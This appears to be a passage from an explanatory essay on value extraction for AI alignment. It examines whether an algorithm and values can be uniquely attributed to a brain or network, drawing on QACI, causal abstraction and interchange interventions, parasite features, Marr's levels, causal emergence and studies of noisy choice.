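Tamsin Leake's Question-Answer Counterfactual Interval (QACI) avoids attributing a decision algorithm to anyone. A person receives a file containing a question and has a fixed interval, such as a day, to write an answer in another file. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the first file had contained a different question. *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan* explains the reasoning and the mathematics. *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, from Leake's research organisation, argues that data causally connected to a human is easier to target than something like diamonds, which would need a definition that still holds if our theories of physics change.

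The AI still has to find the file in a complete physical description of the world, which raises the problem of Putnam's rock again, because any object contains any file under some encoding. QACI gives each way of extracting the file a weight that falls with the length of the program that does it. Suppose the file holds a million random bits, and a program of 10,000 bits can read it from the right disk. A program that "reads" the same file from a rock has to contain the million bits itself. With weights of 2^(−length), the disk program gets about 2^990,000 times as much weight as the rock program. No ordinary choice of programming language would reverse a gap of that size.

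Copies of the question are a bigger problem. A backup on another disk might take only a few more bits to find, and replacing the question there would not change what the person reads, so the person would still answer the original question. QACI also leaves the hardest work to the person in the interval. If that person were trying to fill the world with diamonds, the AI would try to do the same.

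## What happens when algorithms are attributed to systems whose workings are fully known?

Nobody can check whether a method such as Ku's picks the right algorithm for a brain, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Computer chips and artificial neural networks are easier to study because researchers can record every part, set any part to any value, and rerun the system as often as they like. Engineers also know the right answer for a chip, because they designed it.

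### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which made an exact simulation possible. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, as a neuroscientist would treat the behaviours of an animal.

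In the textbook account, the chip repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then either changes the contents of small internal stores or exchanges data with the outside. A good method should lead from the data towards this account.

One method sorted the transistors into types by their connections. It found some sensible groups, such as transistors that hold a value from one clock tick to the next, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. Another method removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong is part of something like an adder, which that game happens to need, but a neuroscientist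 might conclude from these results that the chip contains a Donkey Kong transistor.

Jonas and Kording do not dismiss wiring diagrams, since their simulation depended on one. They think removing transistors would have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation, but animals rarely do only one thing at a time. A search for the cells Mara needs in order to help her neighbour could likewise find cells that have nothing to do with why she helps.

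### Swapping a state between two inputs

Both of these methods start from data and wait for an algorithm to emerge. Another approach starts with a candidate algorithm and tests it. It relies on causal abstraction, a relation in which interventions on a simple model match interventions on a detailed one under a mapping. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose that a system implements an algorithm when the algorithm is an abstraction of it in this sense. If L is the detailed system, H the algorithm, and i an intervention on L, they require that

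τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where τ translates states and ω translates interventions. This is Ku's test of two routes to the same result, with interventions added.

The main example is a puzzle that psychologists use to test abstract thought. The subject sees two pairs of items and must say whether the pairs show the same relation, meaning that both match or both mismatch. An obvious algorithm uses one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second pair matches, then answers yes if the two variables agree.

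An interchange intervention tests whether a network runs this algorithm. A researcher picks out the cells that supposedly carry the second variable, runs the network on a base input and on a source input, then runs the base input again while overwriting those cells with their values from the source run.

| Run | First pair | Second pair | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: two diamonds, a smile and a frown | match | mismatch | no |
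| Source: a star and a circle, two smiles | mismatch | match | no |
| Base with the second variable from the source | match | match | yes |

Neither input alone produces a yes, so a yes after the swap is evidence that the chosen cells carry the variable. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small, hand-built network that passes. One of its cells holds the amount by which the first item exceeds the second, or zero if it doesn't, and a neighbouring cell holds the amount by which the second exceeds the first. The two cells are equal exactly when the items match. Networks that learn the puzzle are less tidy. In one earlier experiment, no group of cells in a trained network played the role of either variable. The algorithm fitted only after a rotation, which replaces the activities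 of single cells with weighted sums across many cells. Distributed alignment search finds a suitable rotation by repeatedly adjusting it to raise the score.

Swapping can only exclude algorithms that differ in more than their labels, so it can't settle the dispute about the pond animal.

### Several algorithms in one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how many algorithms can be ruled out when a system's workings are fully known. They trained networks to compute simple logical functions and kept them small enough to try every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three cells each, computed XOR, which can be done in several ways. For example, one can check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or check that either the first is true without the second or the second is true without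 the first.

Two candidate algorithms reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy on this network, and each fitted in more than one place. Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite order, first looking for parts of the network that could do the task alone, then interpreting them. Many parts did the task without error, and a single part allowed several interpretations. The comparison held the level of detail fixed, so these were not descriptions of the same process at different levels.

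Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network might accept several explanations of it. Having several is a bigger problem for value extraction, because an AI would look for what a person cares about among an algorithm's intermediate variables, and two algorithms that produce the same behaviour have different ones.

### Perfect scores from untrained networks

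Rotations are a small class of maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's state. They proved that any algorithm then passes the swap test on any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as texts and digital images can.
- Every layer is in a different state for every input, so no layer loses information about the input.
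- In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and cells to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare cell in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answers, and so does the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, almost surely satisfy the second assumption when their weights are random, even though that assumption looks strong.

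The proof works because a layer's state identifies the input. A map can therefore decode the input, calculate the algorithm's variable from it, and place the result in a separate coordinate. Swapping that coordinate creates combinations that no input produces. The map sends each of these to a network state that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The layer always has enough states for this, because it has uncountably many and the swaps need only countably many.

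The layer plays the same role as the tape in Chalmers's input-memory construction, and the map does the computing, like the translator in Aaronson's waterfall example. The result is harder to dismiss than Putnam's rock example because it holds under interventions. Requiring the components of a combinatorial-state automaton to occupy separate regions doesn't rule it out either, since the map can mix the whole layer together.

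A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could find such maps. They used reversible neural networks as maps and trained them on swaps. For the puzzle with two pairs, the network they studied had three layers of 16 cells. With rotations as maps, the accuracy of the obvious algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map scored over 80 percent.

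The second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one inner variable that records whether the giver is the person named first or second. After training on a million swaps, the nonlinear maps reached 100 percent accuracy on models of every size with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to master the task only around step 3,000 of its training, but an eight-layer map fitted the algorithm to it almost perfectly from the start.

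A third algorithm for the puzzle, which only stores the first item, stayed near 50 percent with every type of map, probably because the map was too small to learn what the proof requires. In the Pythia test, the map for the random model had apparently memorised facts about particular names, since its fit collapsed when the test sentences used names that were absent from its training. The fit to the fully trained model stayed perfect with the new names.

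The theorem no longer applies if only linear maps are allowed, but that restriction would also miss some real structure. For example, language models appear to store the days of the week around a circle. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade off a map's accuracy against its complexity. The two-part code had the same problem with Fred's hatred.

### A neuron that does nothing

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show that linear maps are unreliable too. It starts with a language model that uses singular and plural verbs correctly, then adds a neuron that is at −1 when the subject of the sentence is a man and at +1 when it is a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

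Consider an absurd algorithm on which men take singular verbs and women take plural ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model also has a number signal, which is −0.4 for a singular subject and produces a plural verb whenever it is above 0. On an axis halfway between the inert neuron and the number signal, at 45 degrees to each, "the man" and "the woman" differ only because of the inert neuron. Copying the woman's value on this axis into the man's sentence raises both quantities by 1, so the inert neuron goes from −1 to 0 and the number signal from −0.4 to 0.6. The model then writes "are" after "the man", as though gender controlled the verb.

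Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. The map combines a direction that separates the inputs with a direction that steers the output, although the network never connects them. They prove that such a linear map exists whenever a layer has both directions and the gap between the two groups of inputs is large enough relative to the spread within each group. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions.

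They then looked for parasites in real models without adding any neurons. Their maps consisted of a rotation followed by a free linear transformation of only two coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, such a map fitted the absurd grammar. Ordinary use would show that this algorithm is wrong, since the model still writes "is" after "the woman". A second case was more misleading. Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion parameters, adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. A plausible algorithm for this has a variable that records whether to carry a one. A successful swap puts the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, which changes the answer from 91 to 81. The two-coordinate map produced such swaps much more reliably than rotations did.

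Further tests suggested that the model hardly uses this variable. Removing the two coordinates lowered its accuracy at addition from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random pairs left it at about 99.1. Networks can compensate for missing parts, so this is strong evidence but not proof. The geometry was also suspicious, because the inputs separated along one direction while the output changed along a perpendicular one. In the genuine case of subject-verb agreement, the two directions largely coincided.

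The woman in the earlier example helps others because she fears gossip. Her brain may also register whether they need help, but not use this information when she decides. If need and gossip went together in every case researchers tested, a linear map could link the record of need to the drive to help. Swaps would then support the interpretation that she acts from sympathy.

Chalmers's strong conditionals are stricter than the swap test and might rule out this mapping. If an experimenter changed only the record of need, the mapping would assign a different value to "sympathy" but her behaviour would stay the same, so the mapping would fail. It would fail Ku's condition, which covers every possible brain state, for the same reason. However, these tests require the experimenter to push the brain into states it may never enter naturally, where even a genuine variable might stop working as usual.

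### Can a true description explain nothing?

Geiger and colleagues accept the 2025 theorem and keep their definition. If a map gives a researcher perfect control over a network in terms of some algorithm, they regard that as a real fact about the network. They read the proof as a recipe for such control. But they do not think every true claim of this kind explains much.

In their example, a second circuit for the puzzle checks whether the first pair match, then computes the final answer directly from all four items, without checking the second pair separately. An observer can still define "the second pair match" as "the answer is yes exactly when the first pair match", and this definition is always correct in ordinary use. Under this redescription, the circuit implements the obvious algorithm. But to set the first variable to "mismatch" while leaving the second alone, an experimenter has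 to replace the rule that computes the answer, rather than just setting some values.

If a child solved the puzzle in this way, we might hesitate to say that the child notices whether two faces match. Geiger and colleagues attribute this hesitation to our expectation that an explanation should predict behaviour in new cases. A child who runs the obvious algorithm on shapes and faces should also be able to solve the puzzle with arrows, once they can tell up from down. We can't be assured of such predictions from a redescription that is foreign to how the system works. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict whether language models would handle altered versions of a task, such as prices in a different currency.

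An AI acting on someone's values needs an attributed algorithm that also fits new cases, and the experiment with unfamiliar names shows that testing for this can expose a false fit. Parasite features are harder to expose because the maps used to find them also worked on examples outside their training data.

### Do networks have natural units?

A more direct defence would be to show that a network has natural parts and to accept only maps that respect them. A typical artificial neuron outputs zero when its total input is negative and passes the input on when it is positive. If two neurons have inputs x and y, the network's response bends at x = 0 and at y = 0, but not at x + y = 0. The bends therefore mark the neurons' own axes, and describing the network in rotated coordinates does not remove them.

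*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) compares two networks of similar design that solve the same task. Weak alignment requires only that a linear map plus a constant shift turns one network's states into the other's. Strong alignment requires individual cells to correspond one to one, apart from rescaling. Yamins and Nayebi prove that weak alignment in two adjacent layers guarantees strong alignment in the earlier layer for every cell whose nonlinearity the network uses to solve the task. If solving the task requires at least 60 such cells in a layer of 100, at least 60 percent of the cells must match.

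A second theorem concerns minimal networks, which have no unnecessary cells. If two minimal solutions to a hard enough task match linearly at the last layer, they also match linearly at every earlier layer. Harder tasks have fewer solutions. Yamins and Nayebi offer this as a reason why networks that learn to recognise images develop cells tuned to stripes at a particular angle, much like those in the visual cortex.

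The inert gender neuron would not count as used, because nothing depends on it. A rule that variables must be located in used cells would therefore exclude the first parasite. But it would also exclude the obvious algorithm for the network that solved the puzzle, because that network's variables could be found only after a rotation. The theorems also describe an ideal that ordinary networks don't meet. Méloux and colleagues cite studies in which researchers removed much of a trained network and found that only a fraction of it was critical to performance.

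Even natural units would settle only part of the question, because they would not show whether a medium voltage in Mara's gate means approval.

### From networks to brains

The failures probably carry over to brains better than the successes do. Jonas and Kording point out that their chip is deterministic and has one type of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron and behaves partly at random. In scale and specialisation, the chip is closer to a tiny worm's nervous system than to a mouse's. A method that can't find the instruction cycle in the chip is unlikely to find a utility function in a person. Likewise, if false algorithms pass swap tests in networks where researchers can set every state, better recordings of brains will not solve the problem.

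The 2025 theorem may not apply to brains, because it requires every layer to preserve everything about the input. The pond animal's taste cell loses information, since it is at 0 whether both sensors are off or both are on. A tiny difference in voltage between these cases would technically meet the requirement, but random fluctuations in a living cell would probably hide it. Brains also have loops, and Sutter and colleagues leave models with loops or randomness to future work.

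Parasite features need only a signal that separates situations and another that changes behaviour, and brains surely have many of both. Neuroscientists commonly fit linear maps between brain recordings and the variables of a model, as Geiger and colleagues note, so they could encounter parasite features in practice. Swaps would be the obvious check, but they require putting a large group of cells into exactly the state it had on another occasion, which nobody can do in a human brain. Geiger and colleagues expect that the right limits on maps will depend on how a system learns, and may differ between brains and artificial networks. If so, experiments on networks can show that a limit is necessary, but not which limit to use for a person.

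## At what level of description should the algorithm be read?

In the network experiments, someone had to decide how detailed each candidate algorithm should be. For a brain, the range of possible detail is enormous. A candidate for Mara could contain a rule for every cell or just a few rules about how she treats her neighbours, and both could be true of her. An AI extracting her values has to know which one to read.

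### What a cash register does, and why

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which to explain an information-processing machine, using a cash register as an example. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds, and Marr argues that only addition meets shoppers' expectations of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the register represents numbers and which steps it takes, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The hardware level covers the wheels or transistors. A child adding on paper may use the same algorithm as the register with different hardware.

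Marr's computational level covers why a system computes what it does, so values seem to belong there. But a cash register adds because the people who use it want a fair bill, and nobody uses Mara's brain that way. If we put natural selection in the place of those users, the answer is again reproductive success.

Marr's levels also don't settle how much detail to include. McClamrock (1991) argues in *Marr's Three Levels* that they are three kinds of question we can ask about a system, however finely we describe it. A computer may run an accounting program written in the programming language Lisp on top of machine language, and each layer has its own algorithm. How many such layers a brain has is an empirical question, and the answer could be many or none.

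### Matching the steps as well as the outputs

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn wanted a model of the mind to go through the same steps as the brain. Buller explains this requirement in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*. Two procedures are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if their intermediate states also correspond one to one, with matching transitions. Suppose a computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. It may be computing (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) + n, or it may add 2n − n at the end instead of n. The two procedures always give the same output but pass through different states, so they are only weakly equivalent.

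To compare steps, we have to know what counts as one step. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of the book *Computation and Cognition*, offers two tests for the brain's basic operations, one of which uses indirect evidence of how much work a process takes, such as reaction times. In a 1966 experiment by Sternberg, which Buller describes, people saw a list of one to six digits and then had to say whether a particular digit had been on it. They took longer for longer lists, but the digit's position made no difference, so they apparently scanned the whole list even after finding the digit. Buller takes this as a warning against assuming that the brain uses the most efficient procedure.

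Pylyshyn's other test is cognitive impenetrability. A basic operation must not change in ways that depend on the person's goals and beliefs, because then it would itself need to be explained by them. This helps with values by setting a lower limit on where to look for them. If Mara's reason for helping her neighbour changes when she learns something new, that reason lies above the level of basic operations. But many levels of description lie above that limit, and Pylyshyn doesn't expect the tests to settle everything. They can show that an operation has smaller steps inside it, but not that it has none, and the two tests may pick out different levels.

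### One woman, three helpers

Suppose Mara takes soup to an elderly neighbour every Sunday, and the neighbour thanks her warmly. We can describe this truthfully in at least three ways.

At the level of neurons, certain cells in Mara's brain fire and cause others to fire. None of this is a wish, and the closest thing to one may be a signal that her brain tends to restore when it drops, such as one that rises when her neighbour thanks her. At the level of habits, Mara has links of varying strength between situations and responses, and years of thanks have strengthened the link between Sunday morning and making soup. At the level of planning, she believes that her neighbour eats badly, wants the neighbour to eat well, and thinks soup is the best way to achieve this.

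Then the neighbour hires an excellent cook.

| Description | What counts as Mara's value | What a helper would do now |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | keeping the signal up | stimulate the cells directly |
| Habits | making and delivering soup | make sure she never runs out of leeks |
| Planning | the neighbour eating well | tell her that she can have her Sundays back |

Mara's reaction would be some evidence. If she went on making soup that nobody needed, the habit description would predict her behavior better than the plan. But all three descriptions fitted her behavior before the cook arrived, and an AI may have to act before such a test occurs.

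### Patterns that are really there

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Dennett's example is a picture of ten rows of ninety dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form stripes, and a printer has added random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the stripes and then listing the exceptions takes far fewer if the errors are rare. Even if a quarter of the dots had the wrong colour, an efficient list of exceptions would take about 730 bits, and describing the stripes would take only a few more. If half the dots had the wrong colour, there would be no saving.

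By this standard, beliefs and desires are real because they let us predict behavior with far less computation. Anyone can predict that a person will duck when a brick flies at them, even though nobody could work this out by tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the chemical signals through the nerves.

Descriptions of Mara's habits and of her plans would both pass, however, since each is much shorter than a list of what her cells do. Choosing between them, as with the two-part code, means deciding how much unexplained detail to accept in return for a shorter description. Dennett thinks the choice depends on practical matters, such as how dangerous errors are and how quickly someone needs a prediction.

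Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires agree in outline and predict her behaviour about equally well over the years, but differ in places. Brown's account predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones's does not. If she does, Dennett argues, Jones may fairly count it as one of the errors the account always allowed for, just as Brown does after wrongly predicting what she would order for dinner. Both patterns can be real, with no deeper fact to decide between them, and the choice is then "up to the observer". That may be tolerable for someone betting on Ella's behaviour, but an AI looking after her would have to know whether she wants to live.

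### Four states, or two

Erik Hoel's theory of causal emergence offers a criterion that leaves less to the observer. It measures how much difference a system's present state makes to its next one. The measure, effective information, assumes an experimenter who puts the system into each of its n states equally often:

EI = (1/n) Σ D(effects of state s ‖ average effects),

where D is the number of bits by which the effects of one state differ from the average over all states.

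*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) describes a family of systems that includes the following example. The system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it moves to A, B or C with probability 1/3 each, and from D it always stays at D. Averaged over the experimenter's interventions, the system goes to each of the four states a quarter of the time.

- Setting the system to A, B or C raises the probability of three outcomes from 1/4 to 1/3, which contributes log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits.
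- Setting it to D raises the probability of D from 1/4 to 1, which contributes log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
- The average is (3 × 0.415 + 2) / 4 = 0.81 bits.

If A, B and C are grouped into one state, both remaining states always lead to themselves. The average effect is an even split between the two, so each contributes log₂ 2 = 1 bit and the effective information is 1 bit. The coarser description scores higher because it drops the random movement among A, B and C. With 99 random states instead of three, the detailed description scores 0.08 bits, while the grouped one still scores 1 bit. According to *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021), the scale at which the measure peaks is the most causally relevant one.

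Part of this advantage comes from how often the experimenter sets the system to each state. The experimenter sets it to D a quarter of the time in the four-state description and half of the time in the two-state one. If the experimenter chose D half of the time in the four-state description too, that description would also score 1 bit. This effect is an intended part of the theory, since Hoel compares a good coarse description to a code that makes better use of a noisy telephone line. But it means that the ranking depends on setting the system to each state of a description equally often.

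A more serious problem for finding values is that the best grouping can leave out what a person wants. Suppose A, B and C are cravings for tea, coffee and juice, which replace one another at random, and D is not being thirsty. The best grouping merges A, B and C, so it shows that the person is thirsty but not which drink they want. Effective information gives weight to differences that reliably affect what happens next, but a passing wish may matter to someone even if it has no such effect.

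Hoel (2025) has since revised the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, arguing that the original version underestimates emergence because it relies on effective information. An AI that had used the old measure to choose a level for Mara might have to choose again.

### Levels that predict themselves

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, start from a feature of computer programs. When a program sets c to a + b, the result depends on a and b and not on what individual electrons are doing. Rosas and colleagues call a level informationally closed if knowing the details below it would not improve predictions of its future. In symbols, if X is the detailed process and Z the coarse one,

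I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z),

where I is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. They prove that this is equivalent to causal closure, which means that every difference below that matters to the level's future is already visible at the level itself.

They also define computational closure. For any process, the simplest automaton that predicts it treats two histories as the same state whenever they lead to the same forecasts. A level is computationally closed if its automaton is a coarse-graining of the automaton for the level below. Informational closure implies computational closure, but not the other way round.

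The four-state system shows how much this narrows the choice. Its states can be grouped in fifteen ways. In six of these, the present group predicts the next group as accurately as the exact state does. Five of the six keep D separate, and the other puts all four states together. Rosas and colleagues treat groupings as equivalent if they carry out the same computation. Because A, B and C lead to identical forecasts, the six groupings reduce to two automata, one with two states and a trivial one with a single state.

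In general, the closed levels form a lattice, an ordering that runs from the most detailed automaton to the trivial one, possibly with many others in between. Rosas and colleagues offer the lattice as a map of which computations happen at which level, and for that purpose they neither seek nor need a single correct level.

Closure might still rule out some descriptions of Mara, but it probably rules out too many. Her beliefs and wishes are a closed level only if knowing about her blood sugar or a mild fever could never improve our prediction of whether she makes soup, and surely it sometimes could. We could ask only for approximate closure. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) requires that the coarse states nearly reproduce their own dynamics and that each can nearly stand in for the detailed states it summarises, but someone then has to decide how much error to allow.

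### How few numbers predict a choice

Experiments on animals and people give some idea of how coarse a good description of choice can be. Li, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained very small artificial networks to predict what individual subjects would choose next. The networks were recurrent, which means that their units carry activity over from one trial to the next and can summarise the past. The subjects chose between options whose payoffs changed over time. Li and colleagues used eight sets of data from six tasks, and these are the results for six of the sets:

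| Subjects | Task | Units needed for about the best predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 monkeys | two options whose payoffs swap | 2 |
| 4 rats | two options that usually, but not always, lead to different places | 2 |
| 17 mice | the same, but the routes also swap | 4 |
| 1,010 people | three options whose payoffs swap | 5–20 |
| 918 people | four options whose payoffs drift | 5–20 |
| 1,961 people | two stages of choice | 5–20 |

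The tiny networks beat every classical model with the same number of changing variables, out of more than thirty tried on the animals and more than ten on the people. The networks have more adjustable settings than the classical models and need more data, between 500 and 3,000 trials per subject. Because each person had made only 150 to 200 choices, Li and colleagues first trained a large network on everyone's choices and then trained small ones to imitate its predictions for each individual.

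Two-stage tasks can separate habits from plans. Suppose a rat chooses the left option, which usually leads to place 1, but this time ends up in place 2 and finds a reward there. A habitual rat will choose left again, because that choice was rewarded. A planning rat will choose right, because right usually leads to place 2. After a reward of this kind, the networks fitted to several rats and mice instead moved towards indifference between the options. No classical model in the comparison had this feature, and the animals that showed it more strongly earned more rewards. So neither habit nor planning was the best coarse description of these animals.

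The networks can also give some evidence about whether a variable is more like a belief or a value. For one monkey, a network with a single unit tracked how strongly the animal preferred one option. In a model that learns values, an unrewarded choice lowers the value of the chosen option, while in a model that infers which option is currently better, it also makes the other option more likely to be the better one. The network's preference drifted towards indifference after repeated failures, as the value-learning model predicts. A record of choices alone usually gives less evidence than this, but the comparison only covers models that people had already thought of.

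Choosing between two levers for juice is much simpler than what Mara does on Sundays, and Li and colleagues expect that richer behaviour may need different methods. They also fitted the networks to behaviour alone, so a good fit shows weak equivalence but not whether the brain takes the same steps. Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025), in *Setting up for failure*, partly close this gap. They automated the search by training recurrent networks to reproduce the characteristic errors humans and animals make in a task, as well as their successes. The networks correctly predicted broad features of recordings from macaque brains.

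### Better explanation for whom?

The commenter who raised Laplace's demon with Ku asked why anyone should care about such patterns, since the demon predicts people perfectly without them. The commenter suggested that preferences are part of our model of a person, not things inside the person that an AI could read. It could then be enough for an AI to predict facts on a human scale.

Ku suspected that this came from the view that only microphysical states exist. Ku, a functionalist, answered that any state that plays the role of a desire is a desire. In practice an AI would use approximations and ordinary evidence about people, but Ku thinks it still needs an accurate idea of what it is approximating.

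Dennett had already explored this question with the Game of Life, a toy world devised by the mathematician John Horton Conway. Cells on a grid switch on or off according to one simple rule, so anyone who applies the rule can predict the whole grid perfectly, as the demon predicts our world. Some arrangements of cells move across the grid, others consume them, and they can be combined into a computer that plays chess, which by one estimate would take around 10 trillion cells. An observer who followed every cell would never make a wrong prediction but might never notice the chess. According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, Dennett similarly replied to the philosopher Robert Nozick that an alien that could compute the physics but never took up the higher point of view would miss something real.

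This seems right, so the demon's success doesn't show that desires are unreal. But it leaves open the question "for whom?" when several real patterns compete. A strong habit plays part of the role of a desire, since it drives action and resists change. A goal in a plan also plays part of that role. Ku narrows the search by considering only algorithms with credences and utilities. That is sensible for someone looking for values, but Ku is stipulating the vocabulary, and even within it Mara's utilities could concern her neighbour's health, soup, or thanks.

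None of these criteria was designed to find what matters to a person, and none does so alone. Compression allows too many levels, effective information can discard the wishes an AI is looking for, and strict closure probably excludes ordinary wishes altogether. The commenter's appeal to people's own standards for what counts as a desire is the most promising addition, though it is partly circular, because those standards are among the things the AI has to extract. Still, an AI could start with a rough everyday description of Mara, learn from it how she judges her own motives, and use that to choose a better description. She might say that the soup was only for her neighbour. Another woman with the same habit might say that the Sunday mornings in the kitchen were what mattered to her, and a helper who read her as a planner would take them away.

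## Do noise and interchangeable circuits rule out a unique answer?

Mara's brain will not exactly follow any description of her that an AI settles on. Neurons are unreliable, so the same signal may make a cell fire one time but not the next. Connections also differ between brains, and within one brain, the cells that do a particular job may change from month to month.

Noise and interchangeable circuits seem to make a unique algorithm even less likely, but they differ in how much they matter. If many circuits run one algorithm, an AI can read the same values from all of them. It is a problem when one circuit fits many algorithms, as Mara's three-level gate does.

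### A pond animal with a shaky drive cell

Ku's test requires the brain's step and the algorithm's step to agree every time, so it doesn't allow for noise. Suppose the pond animal's drive cell fluctuates around its usual voltage with a standard deviation of 2 millivolts. In sweet water, where the usual voltage is +4 millivolts, the cell is above 0 about 98 percent of the time. In neutral water, where the usual voltage is −2 millivolts, it is above 0 about 16 percent of the time, so the animal approaches on roughly one visit in six. An algorithm that always takes the action with the highest expected utility would never approach neutral water, so it fails Ku's test.

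The usual repair is to match probabilities instead of single steps. For every brain state b and every formal state s,

Pr[f(T(b)) = s] = D(s | f(b)),

where D(s | f(b)) is the probability that the algorithm moves to s from the state that f assigns to b.

More than one algorithm passes the repaired test if we look only at the animal's movements. One computes the expected utilities exactly but follows a rule that approaches neutral water 16 percent of the time anyway. Another always takes the option it estimates to be best, but its estimates are noisy. Compression doesn't help us choose between them, because recording which way the animal went takes about 0.63 bits per visit under either one.

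An electrode can help show where the noise enters, which is a fact about the animal. If an experimenter holds the drive cell at exactly −2 millivolts and the animal always withdraws, the randomness was in the estimate. If the animal still approaches one time in six, the randomness comes later, on the way to the muscle.

### Why did Mara go to the other bakery?

The source of the variation in a person's choices affects what counts as her values. Suppose Mara usually buys bread at the corner bakery but goes to another one about one day in five.

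| Reading | What happens in her brain | What she wants | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference plus noise | she judges correctly, then sometimes picks the other bakery by chance | the corner bakery every day | steer her to the corner |
| Exploration | she tries the other bakery in case it is better | good bread over the coming months | leave her alone, or tell her how the other bakery is doing |
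| Noisy learning | her memory of how good the loaves were drifts | whichever bread is better | keep accurate notes for her |

All three readings are consistent with the same one-day-in-five pattern, so researchers change the situation to tell them apart. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, gave 65 people repeated games with two slot machines, one of which paid more on average. In each game, participants first made four plays on machines the researchers chose, then had either one or six free choices. Exploring is worth more with six choices left because people have more chances to use what they learn. On the first free choice, people were more likely to pick the machine that had paid less so far when they had six choices than when they had one. Noise at a fixed level would not produce this difference.

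Variation that looks random may have a cause that the researchers' model leaves out. Wang and Wilson's example is someone who avoids a favourite restaurant because an ex-partner is inside. To test for such causes, they showed every participant each game twice, several minutes apart, without saying so. If something in the four instructed plays determined the choice, people would choose the same way both times. If pure chance made them pick the lower-paying machine with probability p, their two choices would differ with probability 2p(1 − p), or 37.5 percent of the time for p = 0.25. The results fell between the two. Wang and Wilson estimate that the plays people had seen accounted for at least 14 percent of the variability, which leaves up to 86 percent that may be random. Both kinds of variability grew when people had more choices left.

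Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, looked for hidden causes in a much larger dataset from the same task, with 1,392 people and about 1.27 million trials. They fitted flexible neural networks, which could pick up patterns the standard model misses. The networks predicted choices better overall, but choices at the start of long games remained harder to predict than those at the start of short ones. People therefore probably explore partly by choosing at random. If so, the randomness belongs in the algorithm, and a helper who averaged it away would mistake Mara's exploring for errors.

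However, showing people the same game twice doesn't separate exploration from noisy learning. If people remember the four payoffs a little differently each time, their choices will differ too. The two can be distinguished by how long an error lasts, because noise in learning stays in the estimate and affects later choices, while a random choice adds no error to the estimate. Suppose a learner moves its estimate of a bakery halfway towards the quality of each new loaf. If noise makes the estimate two points too high today, it will still be one point too high after the next loaf and half a point too high after the one after that, so several choices in a row will be biased towards that bakery.

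Charles Findling, Valentin Wyart and colleagues used this difference in 2019. They fitted models of learning to people's choices in tasks where the rewards changed over time, and allowed noise in both learning and choosing. Noise in learning caused more than half of the non-greedy choices, meaning those that went against the option with the higher learned value. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, and brief widening of the pupils predicted how variable the learning steps were. Findling and colleagues concluded that most of the variability came from the limited precision of learning rather than from exploration.

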